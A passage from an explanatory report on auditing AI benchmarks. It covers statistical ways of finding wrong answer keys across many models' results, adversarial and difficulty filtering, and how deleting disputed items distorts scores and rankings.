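| 5% | 49 | 27% |

If all five models shared errors on 2% of items, that would be enough to reduce near certainty to a 50% chance. Each model is wrong on 10% of items, so all five would have to share only a fifth of their errors.

The result also depends on how many keys are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 keys were wrong, the panel would flag about 60 of them. With s at 2%, it would also flag 18 sound items, so the probability that a flagged item has a wrong key would rise from 48% to 77%. The same unanimous answer is therefore more likely to mean the key is wrong in a carelessly built benchmark than in a well-checked one.

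Adding models does not help if they share the same mistakes. If twelve models made independent errors, all twelve would answer the same item correctly only 28% of the time, so they would unanimously reject about 8 of the 30 wrong keys. If all twelve made the same mistakes on the misleading items, they would still flag 19 items with correct keys. The probability that a flagged key is wrong would fall to about 30%.

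Yue and Vance's results suggest that s was very low for their panel on MMLU. At most six of the 69 flagged keys could be correct, which is about 0.1% of the 5,406 questions. But s probably rises when questions are hard for the panel. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agree. These unanimous answers differed from the key between 13.4% and 22.3% of the time on three benchmarks, and 79.0% of the time on MedXpertQA, a harder set.

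Answers were unanimous on 29% of the MedXpertQA questions, so on about 23% of the whole benchmark, all eight answers agreed with each other but not with the key. On MMLU, the figure for Yue and Vance's 12 models was 1.3%. Wrong keys could explain some of the difference, since audits have found high defect rates in other expert-written benchmarks. But shared mistakes should also become more common as questions get harder, and unanimity alone can't distinguish a shared mistake from a wrong key.

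*Unanimously Wrong* also tests a way to separate the models' shared mistakes from wrong keys. Researchers retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer on the three easier benchmarks and asked the models again. The majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of cases where it had differed from the key, but in only 3.3–5.5% of cases where it had matched. An answer that changes is therefore more likely to be a shared mistake than one that does not. But most answers that differed from the key stayed the same, and these could include both wrong keys and persistent mistakes. Someone still has to solve each question or trace it to its source to tell which it is.

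## Finding suspect items from the statistics of many models' answers

Counting how many models' answers differ from an item's answer key gives every model equal weight. A table of which models passed which items allows a finer test, because it shows whether strong or weak models failed an item. Researchers use such tables to rank a benchmark's items so that human reviewers can start with the most suspect ones.

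### Item-total correlation

Suppose five calendar assistants attempt five items. In the table, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

| Assistant | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.72 | |

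The last row gives the item-total correlation, the correlation between the results on one item and the total scores. It is positive if better assistants pass the item more often. Item 5 has a negative correlation because the two assistants that do best on the other items fail it and the rest pass.

A wrong answer key could cause this. Item 5 might ask the assistant to add a call at 3 pm London time to a New York user's calendar, while the key puts the call at 3 pm New York time. Assistants A and B would then fail because they convert the time, and the other three would pass because they don't.

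Simpler measures would miss item 5. Looking for items that most assistants fail would turn up item 4, which they fail only because it is hard. Looking for items that split the assistants almost evenly would not single out item 5, since items 2 and 3 also split them three to two.

Five assistants are too few for a real analysis. If three of the five passed an item by chance, they would be the three weakest one time in ten.

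### Three statistics and one assumption

Truong and colleagues used this approach on nine benchmarks, with results from between 40 and 91 models per benchmark. They calculated three statistics for each item:

- The item-total correlation.
- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other items. A tetrachoric correlation treats each pass or failure as the visible result of a continuous quantity crossing a threshold, and estimates how strongly the quantities behind two items are correlated.
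- The item scalability coefficient, which adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and compares the sum with the variation expected by chance.

A low or negative value makes an item suspect. The argument for this is based on the assumption that a model's average score contains all the information in the results about its ability.

1. If so, two models with the same average have the same estimated ability, whichever items they passed.
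2. This is possible only if a single ability determines the chance of passing each item, and if that chance follows a particular formula, the Rasch model. (The proof also assumes that, for a model of given ability, passing one item does not affect the chance of passing another.)
3. In the Rasch model, the chance of passing rises with ability on every item.
4. Models that are more likely to pass one item are therefore more likely to pass any other, so apart from chance, no two items should have a negative correlation.

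Ranking models by average score already relies on something like this assumption. Some of the same researchers report in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) that Rasch ability and average score rank models in the same order.

Experts then reviewed the 50 items in each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were defective. One econometrics question asks what a parsimonious model is, and the answer marked correct is "Includes too many variables", the opposite of the right answer. In a Thai exam question about counting nouns, the scanning software had probably misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking three, which left no correct option.

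The 84% is the highest of nine results, and it should be compared with the share of randomly picked items that are defective, which can be large. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded on HELM, about 30 had a fault, and 28 of those faults were in the grader. Picking from these questions at random would have had a precision of about 30%.

They also tested the statistics against the earlier review by Vendrow and colleagues, which had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as defective (8.8%, not the 5% given in Stanford AI Lab's summary). All three statistics found defects faster than a ranking by how evenly the models split. Each missed some defects, and they flagged partly different questions. Flagging a question if any of the three was suspicious eventually found more defects than requiring all three, but produced more false alarms at first. The experts also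 found 16 defective GSM8K questions that the earlier review had missed.

Revising GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Defective items can distort rankings this much, and that also weakens the method for finding them, because it uses total scores to decide which models are strong. If faulty items put a strong model near the bottom, it counts as weak, and an item that it rightly passes can look suspicious. The method therefore works best when most items are sound.

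### A curve for each item

Item response theory, the branch of educational testing that includes the Rasch model, describes each item by a curve. The curve gives the probability that a model of a certain ability will match the key. The four-parameter version is:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

- P is the probability that the model matches the key.
- θ is the model's ability, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
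- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply P changes around b.
- c is the floor, the probability for a very weak model. It would be 0.25 for random guessing among four options.
- d is the ceiling, the probability for an extremely strong model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

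The Rasch model is the special case in which a and d are 1 and c is 0, so items differ only in difficulty.

For a sound four-option item, a might be 2, b 0, c 0.25 and d 1. The probability of matching the key is then 34% for a model with an ability of −1, 63% at 0 and 91% at 1. If d is 0 and the other values stay the same, the probabilities are 22%, 13% and 3%. The probability now falls as ability rises, as it should if the key is wrong and better models are more likely to choose the correct answer instead.

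### Comparing a high ceiling with a low one

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the ceiling to search for wrong keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request, and the key is the response the builders labelled best. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems.

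1. They removed 137 items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the models gave the same answer. (These checks left out six reward models, which specialise in scoring responses.) This left 19,164 items.
2. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models clearly tended to do better. The most suspicious items therefore had no influence on which models counted as strong.
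3. Keeping these abilities fixed, they fitted each item's curve twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. The other three parameters could vary.
4. They measured how well each curve fitted by its average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to each model's actual result, averaged over the models. A perfect fit scores 0, and worse fits are negative.
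5. They subtracted the result for d = 1 from the result for d = 0.

When d is 1, the curve can only rise with ability or stay flat, and when d is 0, it can only fall or stay flat. A positive difference therefore means that stronger models are less likely to match the answer key.

In the calendar example, the three weakest assistants pass item 5. The best curve with d at 1 is almost flat at 60%, with an average log-likelihood of about −0.67. A falling curve can fit the results almost perfectly, with an average log-likelihood near 0, so the difference is about 0.67. For item 2, which the three strongest assistants pass, the difference would be about −0.67. Real results are noisier, and Land and Bikel's examples of wrong labels score between about 0.05 and 0.4.

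Fitting the curve once and looking for a low ceiling, d, would be simpler but less informative. The fitted d was almost exactly 1 for 12,357 items and almost exactly 0 for 151, so it could not rank the items within either group. It could also be misleading, as with one mislabelled item that had a fitted d of 0.73 even though a falling curve described its results better than a rising one.

### How much the curve adds

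To measure precision, Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to label items as correct, mislabelled or subjective (having more than one acceptable response). The table shows the share of each method's most suspicious items that were mislabelled, excluding subjective items.

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two fits | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Disagreement with the key by the ten best models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
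| Low correlation with accuracy on other items | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Disagreement with the key by all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

Counting disagreement among all 114 models does worst because it also flags items that are just hard for weak models. Counting it among only the ten best models removes most of that problem. Fitting curves improves precision by another 9 percentage points in the top 100 items and 3.5 in the top 200. A builder who can't fit the curves could instead rank items by their correlation with accuracy on other items. This method matches the curves in the top 100 but is 7 percentage points less precise in the top 200.

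Precision is lower further down the list. The difference between the two fits was positive for 874 items, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of these mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other 18,290. That 3% is about 550 items, so the method found only a little over half of the items that GPT-5.4 considered faulty (about 710 of 1,260).

### Wrong labels from a style template

Land and Bikel traced many wrong labels to rules that benchmark builders had applied mechanically. A large group of these labels is in RM-Bench, which tests whether models prefer substance to style. Its builders start with a good response and a flawed one, then produce three versions of each: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with formatting. A "hard" item pairs the concise version of the good response with a detailed version of the flawed one. The builders always label the good response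 as correct, assuming that only its style has changed.

Shortening a response can also remove its substance. For a request to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the concise "good" response is one sentence that restates the task and includes no code, while the "flawed" response contains a working program. Among the chat items, 32% of the hard ones had a positive difference between the fits, compared with 15% of the easy ones and 13% of those in between.

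The template also repeats mistakes from the original pair. In four items about the value of 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5), the labelled response leaves out the parentheses when copying the problem, while the other response copies it correctly.

### The model that judged the labels

The precision figures depend on the judgments of GPT-5.4, which was given arguments from strong models for and against each answer key. If strong models share a mistake, the ranking will flag the item and GPT-5.4 may confirm the flag. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and found almost the same ranking, with precision in the top 100 still at 98%. The result therefore does not depend on including GPT-5.4's own answers in the ranking, but GPT-5.4 could still share mistakes with the other models.

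Land and Bikel also read every item with a difference above 0.05, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real failures but sometimes accepted the answer key for subjective items.

Land and Bikel did not use GPT-5.4 to judge GPQA Diamond, because the questions need expert knowledge. They counted all its keys as correct, so the six GPQA questions with a positive difference, out of 165, count as false alarms. Some may be real defects, since between 3.5% and 8% of the benchmark had been questioned in earlier reviews. But they also describe how a sound question can produce the same pattern as a wrong key, when weak models guess and sometimes match the key while stronger models all choose a plausible wrong option.

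### When a benchmark measures several abilities

The methods so far assume that a single ability explains the results. If a benchmark measures several abilities, a sound item can look defective. WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, is an extreme case. In the version that the research institute Ai2 used, a model passes by refusing to provide the knowledge or by lacking it, so models that reason better tend to score lower. If someone added these questions to a large set of reasoning problems, many of the WMDP questions would have negative item-total correlations even though they work as intended.

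Truong and colleagues show that correlations between items should still not be negative if the abilities are positively correlated and none of them makes passing an item less likely. The correlations can become negative when an ability helps on some items and hurts on others.

A version of item response theory with several abilities replaces the single term a(θ − b) with a sum:

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …)

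Each language model now has several abilities, and each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, fitted statistical models of this kind to the results of 81 language models on HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. They hid a fifth of the results and measured how well each statistical model predicted them. The best version with one ability scored 0.322 (lower is better), and a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258.

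They also looked for items on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had different pass rates despite similar estimated ability. With a single ability, there were 13 such items. With the three separate abilities, only one of them remained. Most of the 13 may therefore have looked unusual only because the first analysis combined different skills. But using separate abilities can also hide real differences between developers' models, so the other 12 may still have problems.

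Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, applies the idea to 16 benchmarks at once, using results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. Without using information about each benchmark's purpose, it found two main abilities, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. It estimates each question's difficulty and how well the question separates stronger from weaker models on each ability. Questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. HarmBench's copyright questions depended much less on safety than its other questions did.

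BenchMIRT can therefore show that an unusual question depends on a different ability, which is a reason to report it separately rather than delete it. It does not by itself show which answer keys are wrong. The sign of a question's discrimination also needs careful interpretation, because the direction of each scale is arbitrary. For example, in Ai2's analysis of HarmBench, a lower value on the safety scale meant a safer model.

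Land and Bikel gave each model a single ability score for everything from arithmetic to judging chat responses. They acknowledge that this may not suit specialised models, and found that reward models did relatively better on preference questions than on factual ones. Their curves also fitted worst in the parts of the benchmarks with the most suspected wrong labels. Wrong labels could cause the poor fit, but so could a second ability that makes correct labels look wrong.

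### Models that have learned the wrong keys

A model can match a wrong key because it saw that key, or similar data, in training. On the preference items that Land and Bikel's method flagged, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it for those benchmarks. Another possibility is that the model just follows the same rules of thumb as the people who wrote the labels, and the answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

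One such model among 114 has little effect on the ranking of items. If most of the strongest models had learned a benchmark's wrong answer keys, their answers would match those keys. The curves for those items would then rise like the curves for sound ones, and the method would miss the defects that inflate scores most.

### Items with identical results and small panels

An item that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot show how results change with ability. Its correlation with the total is undefined, and a flat curve fits it equally well whether d is 0 or 1. Land and Bikel therefore had to examine these items separately. On 27 of the 1,685 they removed, all the models outside the reward group rejected the key. They read those 27 by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective. Because the clearest cases of disagreement with the key never reached the statistical test, a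 builder should list them before fitting any curves.

All these models' answers matched the key on the other 1,658 items. Most of those items are probably sound, but no method in this section could find the defects in any that aren't.

The methods also need many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with smaller panels that kept the same range of abilities:

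| Models in the panel | Top-100 precision, disagreement by the ten best | Top-100 precision, difference between fits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| 15 | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| 29 | 86.2% | 90.0% |
| 57 | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| 114 | 89.0% | 98.0% |

With only seven models, looking at the ten best just means counting disagreement by all seven, which works better than fitting curves. A builder who screens a new benchmark with five strong models is in a similar position, and the five may also be too close in ability to show whether a curve rises or falls. Fitting curves makes more sense after release, when dozens of models have already answered the items and the analysis needs no new runs.

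## What removing disputed items does to scores and rankings

The quickest way to handle a list of suspect items is to delete them all. The fourth premise behind the three steps is that the remaining items still measure what the benchmark is meant to test. Deletion can undermine this premise by removing the items that show which model is better, raising the share of defective items among those left, or eliminating whole topics.

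### Why deleting every split makes the panel tie

Suppose models A and B attempt 1,000 items. A gets 850 right and B gets 800, including 750 that both get right. A alone is therefore right on 100 items, B alone is right on 50, and both fail the other 100. If the builder deletes the 150 items that only one model got right, A loses its 5-point lead, because both models then have 750 right out of 850, or 88.2%.

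The panel models end up tied however many there are and whatever their original scores. On each remaining item, either all of them passed or all of them failed, so their totals are equal. This happens whether or not the deleted items were defective. A's lead of (100 − 50)/1,000 came entirely from the disputed items, because the others add the same amount to both totals.

Deleting only some of the splits has a similar but smaller effect. If the builder deletes a random half of the 150 items, A's expected lead falls to 25 items out of 925, or 2.7 points. Models outside the panel can still get different scores, so a long leaderboard might look normal even though the panel models have moved closer together.

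Disagreement between models is therefore a reason to inspect an item, not to delete it. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical study, the audit found defects in only 13% of the questions on which the four leading models disagreed. At that rate, about 20 of the 150 disputed items here would be defective, and the other 130 would be sound and help show which model is better.

### Repair, deletion and several accepted answers

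A benchmark builder who has confirmed that an item is defective can repair it, delete it or accept more than one answer. An example of a defective item is one that asks an assistant to move "my meeting with Dana" when the calendar contains two meetings with Dana, a one-to-one and a project review.

The builder could repair it by writing "my one-to-one with Dana". This keeps the item, but every model has to attempt it again and a new reviewer has to check the new wording. The repair also changes what the item tests, since an assistant no longer has to notice that there are two meetings. Repair makes most sense when items are expensive to write, as with FrontierMath, where Epoch AI corrected most of the faulty problems.

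Deleting a disputed item takes little work and cannot introduce a new mistake, but it reduces coverage. Accepting either meeting keeps the item and avoids penalising a reasonable reading, but it makes the item easier and gives full credit to an assistant that guesses. The builder could also accept a response that asks which meeting the user means. Accepting several answers suits questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether a study's qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

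The table applies these choices to models A and B. It assumes that 20 of the disputed items are ambiguous, that both models' answers to them are defensible, and that A originally got credit for 13 of them and B for 7.

| Treatment | Items | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 points |
| Delete all 150 disputed items | 850 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0 |
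| Delete the 20 ambiguous items | 980 | 85.4% | 80.9% | 4.5 points |
| Accept both answers to those 20 | 1,000 | 85.7% | 81.3% | 4.4 points |

Deleting the ambiguous items gives almost the same lead as accepting both answers. The effect of repairing the items is unknown until the models have attempted the new versions.

### Filters that keep what models fail

Some builders do the opposite and discard the items that models pass. One reason is that a benchmark on which every model scores 95% leaves little room to show progress. Another is that models may pass items by using artifacts, which are accidental clues to the answer.

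*SWAG* (2018) was an early attempt to remove artifacts with an automatic filter. The model being tested reads a video caption and chooses which of four endings comes next. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the builders tested them with four simple classifiers together, which look at features such as length and word choice. They kept replacing the endings that the classifiers could spot until the classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance.

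Stronger models soon learned to use other clues. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT, a Google language model, reached 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the four endings, without the caption before them, so it could pick many of the right answers from the endings alone.

Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag by repeating the procedure, known as adversarial filtering, with stronger models:

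1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each passage.
2. The software splits the data at random and trains BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, it replaces the wrong endings that BERT-Large spots easily.
4. It repeats this with new splits until BERT-Large's accuracy stops falling.
5. People rate the surviving endings, and the builders replace any wrong ones that seem realistic.

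On the video captions, automatic filtering reduced BERT-Large's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because the filter had kept many quite plausible endings that were labeled wrong. The last step, several rounds of human checks, raised human accuracy to 94% and also raised BERT-Large's accuracy. On the finished benchmark, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a less compute-intensive method called AFLite, which selects from existing items and does not retrain a large model in every round. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues describe the method in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). A language model first converts each item into a list of numbers. The software then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and uses them to predict the answers to the rest. An item's predictability score is the share of predictions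 for that item that match its answer key. AFLite removes the most predictable items and repeats the process.

On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, filtering lowered the best accuracy from 92% to 62%. Le Bras and colleagues also trained a model on the remaining third of the data. On three sets of trick questions designed to catch shallow pattern-matching, it scored 94%, 46% and 39%, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% for a model trained on the full dataset. Results on other tests were mixed, but these gains suggest that many of the removed items contained misleading clues.

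### The fairness objection

Filtering a benchmark by one model's mistakes may be unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by applying AFLite to four benchmarks, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter.

Stronger filters left harder items but also made the rankings unstable. On MNLI, a benchmark similar to SNLI, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45%, and random guessing would give about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few items could change the order.

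Nearly every model also fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none rose. BERT-Large had the highest score of any model on HellaSwag even though it was the filter, but it may have been far enough ahead to stay first despite a penalty.

Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and they also agreed less on the items that stronger filters kept. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several filters might reduce the penalty for any one model, but it would not solve the low agreement, which occurred with every filter. For such items, they propose collecting more human labels and scoring models on how well they predict the range of human answers.

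These were small models by current standards, trained separately for each benchmark, so the effects may be larger or smaller for today's models. But any filter that selects items a model gets wrong tends to lower that model's score.

Zellers and colleagues hoped that benchmark builders would keep making harder versions as models improved. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress on such "dynamic" benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

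### How a difficulty filter concentrates defects

Benchmark builders still filter questions for difficulty. *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 124 expert-written questions about scientific papers, such as finding the table that supports a claim. Each question's writer tests it once on four models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5) and can submit it only if at least one of them fails. A second person then checks that the paper contains the answer, that the wording is clear, that the answer key is correct and that at least one model failed.

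Because each model gets only one attempt, an easy question can pass this filter by luck. If each of the four models gets a random 10% of attempts wrong, at least one will fail 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). An author whose question is too easy can also reword it and test it again. Making the wording less clear is one way to get a failure, so the second reviewer has to catch unclear wording, but may miss other readings because they see the answer key during the review.

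A difficulty filter raises the share of defective items because models fail defective items more often than sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items (5%) are defective, and a model fails 90% of the defective items and 20% of the sound ones. If the builder keeps only the items that this model fails, 45 defective items and 190 sound ones remain. Defective items now make up 19% of the benchmark (45 of 235).

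The effect depends heavily on the rule. The table uses the same failure rates for four models and assumes that they fail independently.

| Rule for keeping an item | Sound items kept | Defective items kept | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four models fails | 561 | 50 | 8% |
| One particular model fails | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| All four models fail | 1.5 | 33 | 96% |

SciDocBench uses the first of these rules, which raises the share of defective items much less than a rule that requires every model to fail. Real models fail some of the same items, which brings all three results closer to 19%. If the four models always failed the same items, the three rules would keep the same 235 items.

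The share of defective items in the benchmark grows as models improve. If each model failed only 5% of the sound items, defective items would make up 22% of the benchmark under the first rule and 49% under the second.

Human reviewers therefore face a higher proportion of defective items after filtering. Suppose they find 80% of the defects and reject no sound items. About 1% of the items they kept would be defective if they reviewed all 1,000 original candidates, compared with 4.5% if they reviewed only the 235 that one model failed.

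### Effects on panel models and topics

Two of SciDocBench's four screening models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.5, are also among the 13 models on its leaderboard. They score 53.4 and 50.4 out of 100, compared with 62.6 for the leader, Claude Opus 5. Some questions may have entered the benchmark only because one of those two failed them, which would lower that model's score relative to models not used for screening. Wu and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect. It is probably smaller than in the single-filter experiments, because a question could enter if any of the four models failed it.

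Other filters raise the panel models' scores relative to those of other models. Suppose five panel models all give the same wrong answer to 20 sound items, and the builder deletes these items on the assumption that their answer keys are wrong. A panel model that had 850 right out of 1,000 now has 850 out of 980, or 86.7%. A model outside the panel also had 850 right, but 15 of those were among the deleted items, so it now has 835 out of 980, or 85.2%. The outside model has dropped from a tie to second place because it lost credit for questions that the panel got wrong.

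Deletion can also remove most of the items on a topic. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calendar items involve time zones, and the panel disagrees on 60% of these but only 8% of the rest. Deleting every disputed item removes 30 time-zone items and 76 others. Time-zone items fall from 5% of the benchmark to 2.2%, although they may be the best test of whether an assistant can manage a calendar.

A builder can also remove a topic deliberately. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, removed all of MMLU's questions on moral scenarios because the questions look very different from the rest and because other researchers doubt that machines should be tested on morality in this way. These may be good reasons, but they concern what MMLU should measure, not whether particular questions are faulty. Scores on the shorter version are no longer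 evidence about moral judgment.

The main step in Gupta and colleagues' method is to remove questions that all seven panel models answer correctly with high confidence. They keep a random 10% of these questions to test whether a future model has lost an ability that current models share.

### When disagreement is what the benchmark measures

Some tests, such as those of preferences or opinions, are meant to measure differences between models. Their questions may have no correct answer, so disagreement among models does not suggest an error in the answer key.

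*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tests whether one model can make the same choices as another after reading the other's description of itself. Each item offers two options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, two runs of the same model scored 0.979 on average, and unrelated models scored about 0.89. An effective description would narrow this gap, but the gap would have almost disappeared if the builders had deleted the items on which models differ.

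The researchers designed their filter to keep items on which models disagreed with each other and remove items on which individual models gave unstable answers. They tested 200 candidate items on six models and fixed the selection rule before looking at the results. An item had to get a valid answer at least 90% of the time, and at least five of the six models had to keep their original choice when the two options swapped places. The rule then ranked the remaining items by how much the models disagreed and limited the number selected from each category.

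All 90 rejected items failed the stability test, which swapped the options. Ranking the items by how well they separate the models therefore removed none, and the final 110 are all the items that passed the test. The test was also stricter than intended. Under the planned threshold of two-thirds of the models, 40 of the rejected items would have passed. Babu and colleagues discovered this mistake after selecting the items, and they reported it but kept the selection.

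Even this filter removed all but two of the questions in the aesthetic taste category, because most were unstable. Those questions were meant to show how much scores vary when models have no real difference in preference, so Babu and colleagues used repeated runs of the same model instead.

### Whether rankings survive bad items

Benchmark builders may not need to worry so much about individual items. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives part of the reason, which is that models' scores change from one dataset to another but their rankings often stay the same.

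The main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that shaped image-recognition research in the 2010s. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web images. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, a benchmark is more useful for ranking models than for the scores it gives them.

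A simple calculation shows why random errors in the answer key might not matter much. Suppose each question has two options and a share e of the keys is wrong, regardless of how any model answers. A model with true accuracy p then has an expected score of:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

A better model still has a higher expected score as long as fewer than half of the answer keys are wrong. With 10% of keys wrong, models with true accuracies of 85% and 80% would score 78% and 74%, which narrows the gap between them from 5 points to 4.

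Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems conclude that if annotators are unreliable, the best way to compare models is to collect one label per item rather than several. Suppose a benchmark builder can afford 999 labels, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The builder could label 999 questions once, or label 333 questions three times and take the majority answer. The second option reduces wrong answers in the key from 10% to 2.8%, but leaves a third as many questions for comparing models.

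| | One label each | Three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 999 | 333 |
| Wrong keys | 10% | 2.8% |
| Expected gap between the two models | 4.0 points | 4.7 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The standard errors assume that the two models answer 15% of the questions differently. The larger, noisier set shows more reliably which model is ahead, because the extra questions more than make up for the extra errors.

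Gupta and colleagues filtered out 43% of MMLU and 69% of ARC, a set of school science questions. The top score on ARC fell from 93.9% to 83.0%. The ranking of the 11 language models hardly changed, with only two pairs of neighbouring models swapping places across three benchmarks.

Arithmetic partly guarantees this. Removing a question that every model answers correctly subtracts one from every total, so it cannot change the order. In the example of models A and B, deleting the 750 items that both pass would leave A with 40% and B with 20%. A would still lead, but by 20 points instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when builders remove defective items. The new scores also correlated better with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, which is stronger support for their filter.

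Other evidence suggests that rankings can change. DeepSeek-R1 rose sharply when researchers revised GSM8K, and Phang and colleagues found that rankings changed with the choice of filter. The calculation above assumes that errors are unrelated to the models' answers, which is false for many defects. A grader that rejects "$7.00" penalises only the models that write prices that way, and a wrong answer key rewards models that have memorised it.

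The ImageNot result may also not apply to current leaderboards. The researchers trained every model design on the same data, but companies train their language models on different data, which may include different parts of a benchmark. Rankings are more likely to stay the same when models' scores are far apart than when the top three are within a point of one another.

Even a perfect ranking would not be enough to support the fourth premise. A hospital choosing between two assistants might need to know only which is better. But if it needs to know whether either makes few enough mistakes to use, it needs accurate scores, and both defective items and the removal of disputed items distort them.

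### Safeguards for removal

A builder should write the removal rule before seeing how it affects the models' scores. Otherwise, the builder can easily find good reasons to delete items that a favoured model fails. Fixing the intended rule in advance also let Babu and colleagues report how the actual rule differed from it after their mistake with the stability threshold.

A leaderboard should leave out the models that screened its items, or mark them if the builder cannot avoid including them. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to judge how difficult the benchmark is. Screening with several models from different companies is better than using one, though they may still make the same mistakes.

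A person should confirm each defect before the builder deletes the item, preferably without knowing how the models did on it. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) came close to this with a benchmark of bioengineering questions. They tested the models on 380 multiple-choice questions, then combined the questions with the highest and lowest accuracy into a set of 40. Experts from other research groups reviewed the set without knowing which questions were which. The experts flagged 21 for revision or removal, and the published scores use the other 359 questions.

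The audit rightly included questions that models passed. But the experts faulted more than half of the 40 questions they saw, and 340 others had no such audit. The 40 were extreme cases, so the defect rate among the rest is probably lower. Even at 5%, another 17 questions would be defective.

Benchmark builders should publish scores from before and after they remove disputed items, along with the deleted items and the reason for each deletion. Ye and colleagues give only the scores after removal, but readers can still calculate the range of possible scores before it. A model that scored 90% on the remaining 359 questions got about 323 right. On all 380, it would have scored between 85.0%, if it failed all 21 deleted questions, and 90.5%, if it passed them all.

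As with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a higher score after removal does not show that the deleted items were faulty. Deleting the same number of items at random, many times, provides a useful comparison for changes in the ranking. If random deletions often change the ranking, the new order may be due to chance. If they rarely do, the result depends on the particular items removed, and readers have good reason to look closely at why they were removed.
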